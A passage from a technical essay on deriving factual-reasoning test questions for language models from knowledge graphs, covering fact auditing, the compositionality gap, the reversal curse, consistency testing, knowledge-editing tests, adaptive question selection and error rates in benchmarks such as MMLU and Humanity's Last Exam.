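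For ontologies, a reasoner can compute a conclusion's justifications, which are sets of axioms that entail the conclusion but would not if any axiom were removed. A conclusion can have several justifications, and a question based on it loses its support only when every justification contains a retracted axiom. Finding them all can take a long time because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology.

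Simpler records are often enough. Zhang and colleagues store each question with its supporting facts and a query, so a tester can run the query again when Wikidata changes. Zhong and colleagues could find MQuAKE's conflicts with a program because every question came with its chain of facts. Their repaired version uses the chains to leave out conflicting edits for each question, so they didn't have to discard a third of the subset. Questions whose expected answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption need a different record because they depend on a fact being absent. The tester has to recheck them when someone adds a fact.

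Requiring a second derivation also reduces errors, but only if the derivations are independent. If each fact has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all true is 94.1 per cent. With f₆ as well, the chance that at least one derivation uses only true facts is 97.9 per cent. It can't exceed 98 per cent, because both derivations need f₃. Two derivations with three premises each and none in common would both contain a false premise only 0.35 per cent of the time. Even then, facts in both may have come from the same careless import. In a simple hierarchy, where each place has just one place directly above it, there is no second derivation, so the tester would need another store of facts.

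### Deciding what to check

Checking the facts with the highest fan-out first uses people's time efficiently. In the example with 10,000 births, the 50 region links and 500 city links make up about 5 per cent of the facts. Checking and correcting all 550 would reduce the share of questions with a false premise from 5.9 to 2 per cent. Checking 550 random birth facts instead would correct about 11 errors and hardly change that share.

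The tester can check a sample of the remaining facts. Marchesin and Silvello describe a method that groups triples by subject, chooses groups with a probability proportional to their size, and checks a few triples in each. This saves work because an annotator who has looked up a person can check several facts about them. The annotators work in batches and stop when the margin of error is small enough. *KGEval* (2016) argues that purely random sampling wastes effort because it ignores connections between facts. In its small example, checking three of eight facts is enough to infer the accuracy of the whole set.

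An audit of the facts can't reveal unsound rules or bad wording, so the tester also needs to check a sample of finished questions. It makes sense to stratify this sample by rule and number of premises, sampling each group separately and weighting the results by group size. For example, annotators might check 100 questions from each of three groups in a test of 7,200.

| Group | Questions in the test | Errors in 100 checked |
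|---|---|---|
| Inversion, one premise | 2,400 | 1 |
| Transitivity, two premises | 3,600 | 4 |
| Composition, three premises | 1,200 | 12 |

The weighted error rate is 4.3 per cent. The unweighted rate, 17 errors in the 300 questions checked, is higher at 5.7 per cent because composition questions make up a third of the sample but only a sixth of the test. Dropping the composition questions would reduce the estimated error rate to 2.8 per cent and leave 6,000 questions.

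Language models can help form the groups even if their verdicts are unreliable. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use combined predictions from language models to sort facts into groups, then estimate the accuracy from samples of each group. If the models sort the facts badly, the estimate becomes less precise, but it stays unbiased as long as people check a random sample from every group.

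The annotators should record the cause of each error as well as the verdict. A wrong birthplace may affect one question, while a misplaced region affects hundreds, and the provenance record shows which ones. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the expected one, the tester should look for a premise that the affected questions share.

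## What a wrong answer shows about the model

The expected answer to Ho and colleagues' question about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather is James Hanks. A model that gives another answer may lack a fact it needs, either who Lincoln's mother was or who her father was, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them. The question may also be faulty, because historians disagree about who Nancy Hanks Lincoln's father was. An answer that mentions this disagreement is more accurate than the fact store. All three cases lower the score equally, but only the failure to combine facts is evidence of poor reasoning.

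### Asking about the premises

To separate the causes, the tester asks about each premise on its own and then asks the derived question. In this example, the questions are who Lincoln's mother was, who Nancy Hanks Lincoln's father was, and who Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. Each question needs a new conversation so that the model can't take the premises from its earlier answers.

The conditional failure rate is the share of wrong conclusions among questions for which the model got every premise right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with describing this kind of failure in 2023 as the "compositionality gap". The table uses invented figures for 1,000 derived questions with two premises each.

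| Answers about the premises | Questions | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 560 | 140 | 20% |
| At least one wrong | 300 | 60 | 240 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 38% |

The model gets 38 per cent of the derived questions wrong. For 700 of the questions, it gets all the necessary facts right, but it still answers 140 of these wrong, a conditional failure rate of 20 per cent. The other 240 wrong answers are weak evidence about its reasoning, because in each case it is wrong about at least one fact it needs.

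Faulty questions can end up in either row. If the store lists the wrong father for Nancy and the model gives the right one, the tester marks the model wrong on that premise and counts the question as a gap in its knowledge. In the top row, the model agrees with the store about both premises, so it should also agree about the conclusion, even if a premise is false. That leaves the rule, the wording and the scoring as possible faults in the question or its marking. If a person reads the 140 failures and finds 35 questions with such faults, removing them lowers the rate to 105/665, or 15.8 per cent.

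The model can also give a right answer without making the inference. In 60 cases it gave the expected conclusion despite getting at least one premise question wrong, perhaps by guessing or because its training data stated the conclusion outright. Some of the 560 right answers in the top row may also have come from guessing or recall, so the inference may fail more often than the rate suggests. Open premise questions mostly avoid the problem of guessing, but with yes/no questions a model that guesses on both premises still gets both right a quarter of the time.

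The rate is also hard to compare across models. A model that gets more facts right has more questions in the top row, and the additional ones probably concern obscure people and places. A fair comparison uses only questions whose premises both models get right.

### Drowzee's failures

In 2024, Li and colleagues judged the cause of each failure from the explanation the model gave, without asking about the premises separately. ChatGPT's hallucination rate was 42.1 per cent, and the rates for the six models from 2023 ranged from 24.7 per cent (GPT-4) to 59.8 per cent. The models did worst in natural science and mathematics, where many questions concerned astronomical objects that few people write about.

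Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the failures by cause. It attributed about half to faulty inference and about 40 per cent to faulty knowledge, with some in both groups, and they conclude that weak reasoning is the main cause. But when they reviewed a random 100 failures by hand, they found that GPT-4 had sorted only about 71 per cent correctly. Moving six of every 100 failures from inference to knowledge would reverse the order of the two causes, so the sorting is too inaccurate to support the conclusion.

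Some wrong answers are hard even for a person to classify as errors of knowledge or of inference. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of wildfires from 2023, mostly without dates, and asked whether the North African fires came first. The model answered "yes" because they were first on the list. Li and colleagues class this as an error of knowledge, but one could equally call it a bad inference from the order of the list.

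Transitivity, which triggered the most hallucinations, was closely followed by composition, but wrong expected answers may explain some of these results, as noted earlier.

Drowzee's prompt may also have made the models look worse at inference than they were, because they had to answer before listing the knowledge they used. In one case, Mistral 7B gave a wrong answer about the 1874 Canadian election, then listed facts from which the right answer clearly followed.

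### Inversion and the reversal curse

Inversion is the simplest of the rules, but a model trained on a fact in one direction can fail to give it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts stated with the description first, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest version was right 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When the training sentences began with the name instead, the model was right 50 per cent of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

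They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for each parent's child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. Because GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair, its conditional failure rate was 67 per cent. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about individuals, which would exaggerate the effect. But the early Llama models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming parents than children.

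GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when the forward version is in the prompt. So the model can use the relation between parent and child, although the table above would count these failures as failed inferences. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this reading with a controlled experiment on data from a fact store. When the training text included facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that even models that can reverse facts store the two directions as separate entries. A model may therefore have to learn a single triple from a fact store as two separate facts.

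Training can reduce the problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a small model's training data and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent.

Larger recent models do far better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage up to the answer and had it supply the rest. They then asked about the fact in both directions, without the passage. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse without reasoning first. With reasoning, it recalled about 95 and 93 per cent.

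In multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse in the reverse direction, and nine did better. Like a multiple-choice question, a derived yes/no question such as "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer a parent of Tom Cruise?" contains both names. The model only has to recognise the pair, so such questions probably miss most reversal failures. To find them, a tester has to ask an open question, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The reversed relation must also be the right one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so swapping the names can produce a faulty question.

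When a strong model gets a premise wrong, it has often stored the fact but failed to recall it. In the same experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those it had stored, against 84.6 per cent for the most visited pages. Asking again with reasoning switched on recovers many of the facts that a model has stored but cannot recall directly.

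### Two steps without writing

To answer the Lincoln question, the model has to find Lincoln's mother and then her father. If it is allowed to write before answering, it can write "Nancy Hanks Lincoln" and continue from there. If it has to answer at once, it must do both steps internally, which researchers call latent two-hop reasoning. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studies of models' internal workings show that a model often finds the middle entity, here Nancy, but doesn't use it in later processing.

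*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests this with invented facts, so the models can't have memorised the conclusions. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned the separate facts but could not combine two of them without writing out the steps. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew, which suggests that artificial facts are an imperfect substitute for real ones.

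Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, combined real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written about. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
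| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers carry no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17 per cent on the two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and counted any response that still showed reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10 per cent.

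Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on combined questions when it could write out its reasoning. It recalled 99.7 per cent of the individual facts, and with reasoning it answered 96.8 per cent of the combined questions correctly. Without reasoning it did worse than Opus 4, so it answered less than 31 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. If it can also recall the individual facts without reasoning, its conditional failure rate on two-step questions is at least two thirds when it has to answer at once and a few per cent when it can reason first.

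Supplying the facts in the prompt also helps strong models. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, it answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly without writing anything down. Smaller models may fail even with the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters received three people's birth years and, for each person, the name of someone else born in the same year. They then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. They answered nearly perfectly when the prompt stated that year directly. With the extra step, none reliably beat guessing (33.3 per cent), though the best reached about 50 per cent when the prompt contained no other text.

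A tester should therefore report whether the models could reason before answering. When a model writes out the steps, a derived question that would otherwise test its ability to combine facts may test little more than recall.

### Consistency tests

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether Kyoto is in Kansai and whether Kansai is in Japan, but "no" when asked whether Kyoto is in Japan. If "located in" is transitive, at least one of these answers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing any geography.

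This kind of test needs no expected answers, so a false fact in the store can't cause a false alarm, but an unsound rule still can. For example, a model whose answers contradict the mined rule about spouses' citizenship may have answered every question correctly.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If a tester finds 50 contradictions among 1,000 sets of three questions, and no question belongs to more than one set, at least 50 of the 3,000 answers are wrong. If the sets share questions, fewer than 50 answers may be wrong. For example, a model that wrongly places a region in Peru, but correctly answers that 50 towns are in that region and not in Peru, produces 50 contradictions from one mistake.

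Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to logic puzzles. A program gives a model some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given those premises. It then rewrites the puzzle without changing its logic and gives the model the new version. For example, it can turn "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The model's answer should stay the same, and it shouldn't depend on whether all birds can actually fly.

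Zhou and colleagues used 20 kinds of rewriting to make 3,091 pairs of puzzles. The puzzles came from existing tests with known answers, so they could also check how often a model gave the same wrong answer twice.

| Model | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
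| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

Consistency tests miss the cases in the last column. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini got almost the same share of pairs right, but o4-mini scored higher on consistency because it repeated more of its mistakes. A model that always answered "unknown" would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore useful only as a supplement to accuracy.

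Reordering or repeating the premises changed the answer in 16 per cent of cases, while replacing meaningful words with arbitrary symbols changed it in 33 per cent. One model correctly answered "true" to a puzzle about machine learning, then switched to "unknown" when symbols replaced the technical terms. This suggests that it had relied on the meaning of the words as well as on the logic. Relying on meaning is even easier when the questions are about real people and places.

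Changes to the conclusion caused slightly more contradictions, at 34 per cent. Some of these rewritings are very odd, such as adding "or five times five equals one" to a statement about TikTok. The new statement is logically equivalent to the original, but few users would write it.

To check for false alarms, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 360 of the reported contradictions. It flagged 54 as doubtful, and human reviewers found that five of those were false alarms, or 1.4 per cent of the 360. The true rate may be higher, since nobody reviewed the cases that GPT-5.4 passed. Some contradictions could also be random, because reasoning models can answer the same question differently when asked again. Repeating the original puzzle unchanged would show how often that happens.

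### Tests of edited models

Knowledge editing, the subject of MQuAKE, also gives testers a way to rule out memorised conclusions. Suppose an edit makes Albert Einstein the husband of Marie Curie. A model that then answers "Ulm" when asked where Marie Curie's husband was born has probably combined the new fact with an old one, because no book says that her husband was born there.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test with six criteria for what should change and what should stay the same after an edit. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

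| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by symmetry, inversion or transitivity | Einstein's wife is Curie |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact as the first step | Curie's husband was born in Ulm |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact as the second step | The husband of Irène Joliot-Curie's mother is Einstein |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Maria Skłodowska's husband is Einstein |
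| Preservation | Other values of the same relation | If an edit gives Curie a third child, Irène and Ève remain her children |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject | Curie was still born in Warsaw |

Average accuracy over all six criteria ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and the editing method. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category. The results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, suggest that which criterion is hardest depends on the editing method. With MEND, the model scored 39.1 per cent on logical generalisation but only 17.0 and 13.6 per cent on the two kinds of composition. With ROME and MEMIT, it scored below 30 per cent on logical generalisation and between 35 and 40 per cent on composition.

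A failure on such a test can mean that the edit itself didn't work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only the edits that passed a check, as the original test does. Like the conditional failure rate, this makes scores hard to compare because they cover different sets of questions. Of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the conditions.

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take facts from DBpedia, mine rules with AMIE3 (a later version of AMIE), and have a language model use both to write questions about consequences, along with their answers. They then edit versions of GPT-2 and score how many words the edited models' answers share with the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

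| Editing method and model | Edited facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

The 24-point difference in the top row is the largest they found, and they conclude that editing a fact often fails to update the facts that follow from it. But the model scored only 24.6 on the edited facts themselves, so in most cases it had probably not learned the new fact and had nothing to infer from.

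The result for Knowledge Neurons is stranger, because the model did better on the consequences than on the edited facts. A simple explanation is that GPT-2 could answer many of these questions without the edit. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the method generalises well, but it is hard to see how an edit that barely changed the model's answers about the facts themselves could have produced correct answers about their consequences.

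The published sample of questions supports that explanation. One rule is, in effect, that if two things have the same thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. The question paired with it is "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?", and the expected answer is "author". Neither has anything to do with thumbnails, and a model that answers "astronomer" is marked wrong. Another rule, about who influenced whom, is paired with a question about where Sagan went to college. The expected answer is Cornell University, but he taught there and studied at the University of Chicago.

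The language model had instructions to write questions that require reasoning with the rule, but evidently it didn't always follow them. Even when it did, the expected answer could be wrong. In the main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. The rule about spouses implies that her husband becomes Australian too, but a model that answers that he is still British has made no logical mistake.

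A better version of this test would use only sound rules and only edits the model has demonstrably learned. It would also run every question before and after the edit, and count only those whose answers should change.

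## Coverage compared with hand-written tests

A test's coverage is the range of matters its questions address, and the test can reveal a model's mistakes only within that range. It helps to consider six measures of coverage separately, because a derived test can do very well on one and badly on another.

| Axis | What to count | What derivation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | people, places and things in the questions | nothing |
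| Relations | kinds of link, such as "born in" | only those in the rules' conclusions, such as "maternal grandfather of" |
| Rules | inversion, transitivity, each composition | whatever rules the tester supplies |
| Depth | stored facts behind an answer | longer chains |
| Subject fields | geography, medicine, law | nothing |
| Kinds of ability | recalling, combining, explaining, judging | combining |

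The growth can be concentrated in very few subjects. The half a million facts derived from the chain of 1,000 places all concern those places and the relation "located in". A single stored fact about malaria would widen the range of subjects more than all of them.

### How HalluHunter picks its questions

HalluHunter is also designed to steer its questions towards a model's weak points. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* reports results for nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The questions cover the humanities, social science and STEM, and for each field the program has more than 500,000 Wikidata triples about over 10,000 entities.

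In the first round, each model gets 1,000 random questions of each type (yes/no, multiple-choice and open) in each field. Five more rounds of the same size follow, in which each old question leads to a new one of the same type:

1. In one case out of five, the program picks an unused triple whose relation has given the model trouble, meaning an accuracy below 40 per cent.
2. In the other cases, if the model's answer was wrong, the program finds the ten entities most similar to the subject of the question and picks an unused triple about one of them.
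3. If the answer was right, the program picks any unused triple at random.

For example, a model that gets the atomic mass of hydrogen wrong may next have to give the atomic mass of oxygen.

The method does find more errors. Median accuracy fell from 65–71 per cent in the random round, depending on the field, to 37–46 per cent in the last round. According to the paper's abstract, HalluHunter triggers errors in up to 55 per cent of questions, but the detailed results include much higher error rates. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the random round, got about 90 per cent of the open questions wrong in the last round. Some of those answers were probably right, since the scoring method rejects many correct answers to open questions.

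HalluHunter can also chain triples into longer questions. On multiple-choice questions in STEM, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.6 per cent with one fact to 33.4 per cent with four. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 14.2 per cent with four facts, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low. The model may have declined to choose when several options or none seemed right, and HalluHunter counts refusals as wrong.

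### Why the error rate is biased

A high error rate in the later rounds is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong in general, because the program selects questions the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of the facts in a store are easy, and a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about those but only 30 per cent of questions about the hard ones. On random questions it would score 78 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If adaptive selection draws 70 per cent of the questions from the hard facts, the same model scores 48 per cent.

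The bias also makes comparisons between models unreliable. After the first round, each model's questions depend on its own mistakes, so different models get different questions. On multiple-choice STEM questions, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-3.5 by 65.2 to 60.5 per cent in the random round but trailed it by 24.7 to 37.3 per cent in the last. The program may have been better at finding Claude's weak points, so the reversal doesn't show that GPT-3.5 has more scientific knowledge.

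Statisticians correct for uneven selection by weighting each answer by the inverse of the question's chance of selection. In the invented example, this restores the 78 per cent. The correction is hard to apply to HalluHunter, because a question's chance of selection depends on all the model's earlier answers. But the third step of the procedure generates questions from unused triples drawn at random, so a tester could estimate general accuracy from these questions alone and use the rest to study the model's weaknesses.

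With adaptive selection, the program also can't distinguish a model's mistake from a faulty question, and weighting doesn't solve this. If a relation has a bad template or many false triples, the model will seem to do badly on it, and the program will generate more questions with the same fault. Claude Sonnet 4's score on yes/no questions in social science fell to 44.9 per cent in the last round. If half the expected answers were still "no", tossing a coin would have given about 50 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points. The model may have learned some common misconceptions, but it is at least as likely that some expected answers were wrong. Anyone using such a method should have people check the later rounds first.

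### A coverage score that can fall as a test grows

A program that keeps returning to old failures might neglect the rest of the store. To check for this, the paper uses a measure called weighted coverage, which comes from the study of networks, where its name is group degree centrality. Let V be the set of all entities in the store, S the set of entities in the questions, and N(S) the entities outside S that have a direct link to at least one entity in S. Then

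coverage = |N(S)| / (|V| − |S|).

This is the share of untested entities that are one step away from a tested one. Averaged over fields and question types, adaptive selection scored 0.473 and random selection 0.406. In social science, however, adaptive selection scored lower than random selection on two of the three question types and the same on the third.

The measure behaves oddly, as the five-fact store about the Hanazukas shows. The store's entities are Emi, Jun, Kyoto, Kansai and Japan. Counting links in both directions, a test that mentions only Kyoto has a coverage of 3/4, because Emi, Jun and Kansai are neighbours of Kyoto and Japan is not. Adding Emi to the test lowers coverage to 2/3, because she no longer counts as an untested neighbour. A test about only Kyoto and Kansai has perfect coverage, even though it has no questions about either person.

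Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment, where coverage for multiple-choice STEM questions was 0.306 after the first 1,000 random questions but only 0.250 for 5,000. The higher score for adaptive selection is therefore weak evidence that it reached more of the store, and could even mean that it tested fewer entities directly. The measure also ignores relations, rules and depth. Counting the entities and relations in the questions would be more informative.

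### Breadth and depth of a model's knowledge

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "breadth" and "depth" to describe the model's knowledge rather than the test. Its program picks a random entity from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three specific facts. One example, about the actor Robin Williams, requires his occupation, place of birth and children. The program takes all three facts directly from Wikidata without applying any inference rules.

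The program first compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description. If the two differ too much, it treats the entity as missing from the model's knowledge and counts a breadth error. Otherwise it checks the three facts and counts a depth error for each one that is wrong or missing.

For models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the breadth error rate averaged about 55 per cent, against 12 per cent for the large commercial models. The depth error rate fell less, from about 52 to 27 per cent. Large models thus usually recognise the entity in a question but still get many details wrong. Testers who only check whether a model recognises an entity would therefore miss most of a large model's errors.

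The exact rates may be unreliable because the breadth check matched human judgement only 79 per cent of the time. Its 21 per cent disagreement rate is higher than the rate at which it flagged the large models. The accuracy score has a separate flaw, which is that a model gets one of the three points for a question by declining to answer it. A model that declined every question would score a third of the points, while Gemma 2, which almost always tried to answer, scored 19.5 per cent.

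### Starting from cited text

To cover subjects that a fact store lacks, a tester can generate questions from text instead. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. A language model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, checks that the cited document supports it, and turns it into a small graph of triples. A program hides one entity in the graph to serve as the answer, and the model writes a question from the rest. To make a two-step question, the program joins two graphs that share an entity.

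Because the sentences describe events and their circumstances, the questions can be much more specific than a typical triple allows. For example, one question is which company cut off the gas to official buildings in the city of Bender during Moldova's 2025 energy crisis. However, the expected answer is not guaranteed to follow logically from the source, because a language model does the extracting, checking and writing, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

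The quality of the questions is still good. Two people reviewed each of 200 questions and accepted 189. Ten of the rejected questions were badly formed and one had an invalid answer. Given the sample size, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 10 per cent. Generating 1,838 questions from 2,000 articles cost about $18, or one cent per question. The method is limited to short answers and relies on Wikipedia articles citing sources for individual statements.

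### Who and what is in Wikidata

Derived questions reflect which subjects the store covers. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed the entries for 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026. Women made up 28.7 per cent of those with a recorded gender, but only 11.2 per cent of the physicists. Western Europe and North America have 14 per cent of the world's population but account for about 53 per cent of the citizenship statements. Norway alone accounts for 3.4 per cent, roughly fifty times its share of the world's population.

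Only 2.5 per cent of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4 per cent. Kronk could not classify about 508,000 birthplaces, often because they lacked coordinates, and many of these may be villages. Even if all of them were rural, the share would rise only to 23.6 per cent.

Part of this imbalance comes from history rather than editors' choices, since many societies kept women out of the careers that make people famous. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites a finding that Wikidata mirrors real-world gender diversity while Wikipedia amplifies the bias. Whatever the cause, a model that knows little about Nigerian public life can do well on a test if few of the questions concern Nigeria.

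Derivation can make the imbalance worse. A rule that pairs up people who share a citizenship would favour large groups, just as the rule about wars did. The United States has 2.8 times as many citizenship statements as Norway, so it would yield about eight times as many pairs. The rule behind "Was Emi Hanazuka born in Japan?" also can't produce questions about the nearly 64 per cent of people in Wikidata who have no recorded birthplace. Coverage varies by language too. Every person's entry has a name in English, but only 18 per cent have one in Hindi and 5 per cent in Swahili.

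Whether a test favours famous people and places depends on how the program picks its questions. Picking triples at random favours entities with many links, which tend to be well known, while picking entities at random from more than 100 million gives mostly obscure ones. This can change a model's score considerably, because Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models recall facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages less often.

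### What fact stores hardly hold

Triples leave out much of what people want to know. A *procedure*, such as changing a tyre on a slope, has steps in a fixed order and conditions for each. A triple can state a *cause*, and Wikidata has a relation for this, but the triple omits the mechanism and the relative weight of several causes. A good *explanation* depends on what the listener already knows, which a triple also omits. Horn rules can't express *exceptions*, such as "tenants may keep pets unless the lease forbids it". Questions of *judgement*, such as which of two treatments suits a frail patient, often have no single answer to store.

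People have written tests for all of these. PIQA has questions about practical ways to achieve everyday goals, and COPA's questions require choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, which can cover reasons, exceptions and judgement. FOLIO contains logic problems in ordinary English that use "or", "not" and "all", so it tests forms of reasoning that Horn rules can't express.

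Experts wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) after leading models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question contributors, presents HLE as a test at the frontier of human knowledge. But some hard questions require only recall. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers reviewed 144 HLE questions related to physics and dropped 45, nearly a third, because they didn't need several steps of physical reasoning.

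### What hand-written questions cost

According to Vaidya and colleagues, experts spent about 980 hours on FOLIO's 1,435 examples, or 41 minutes each. At that pace, writing the 15,216 questions that Vaidya and colleagues generated from the Disease Ontology would have taken about 10,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because curators had already spent years building the ontology and the generated questions still need checking. The only expert review covered questions from a different ontology.

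Expert writing does not guarantee correct answers either. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contain an error and introduced a corrected subset, MMLU-Redux. OpenAI put the error rate of SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, at about 3 per cent. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported incorrect labels, topic bias and redundant questions in SimpleQA, and provided a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. The criticisms about topics and redundancy would also apply to many derived tests.

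HLE has far more errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for research. The audit found that about 29 per cent of the answers in those two subjects were wrong or misleading. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found 16 incorrect or unphysical answers among the 99 questions it kept.

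In *HLE-Verified*, the most thorough correction so far, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the published explanation, which has no effect on scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

The scores allow a better estimate of how many questions changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10.0 points on the whole test. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26 per cent of the test. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models also gives 26 per cent, close to FutureHouse's figure. The corrections did not change the models' ranking on the whole test, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points. Some of the gains may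 be too large because language models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, although experts made the final decisions.

The better generated tests have error rates of around 5 per cent, which makes them about as accurate as MMLU and much more accurate than the original HLE. Their questions are also easier. Checking where somebody was born takes minutes, while a specialist can take days to check an answer in quantum chemistry.

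### Fresh questions from public facts

If a model's training data contains a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory alone. A tester can reduce this risk by deriving new questions for every use, but the model may already have seen the premises, because they come from public stores and the same facts appear in Wikipedia and many other places. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* argues that developers don't use Wikidata's graph format much for training. Even if that is true, a model can learn the facts from ordinary text.

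An experiment in the same paper shows that rewording test questions does little good if a model has been trained on the originals. Researchers trained Llama 2 on 900 questions it had answered wrongly, then asked about the same triples in a different format, for instance as yes/no questions instead of multiple-choice. Accuracy rose from 35.3 to 68.5 per cent, but barely changed on 500 unrelated questions. A developer could do this on a large scale, because HalluHunter's program and Wikidata are both public.

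Training data that states the conclusions outright is a problem for a test of reasoning, though not for a test of knowledge. Vaidya and colleagues hope that questions about derived axioms will make it easier to separate reasoning from prior knowledge of a public ontology. That should work for obscure combinations of facts, but hardly for well-known conclusions, such as that Kyoto is in Japan.

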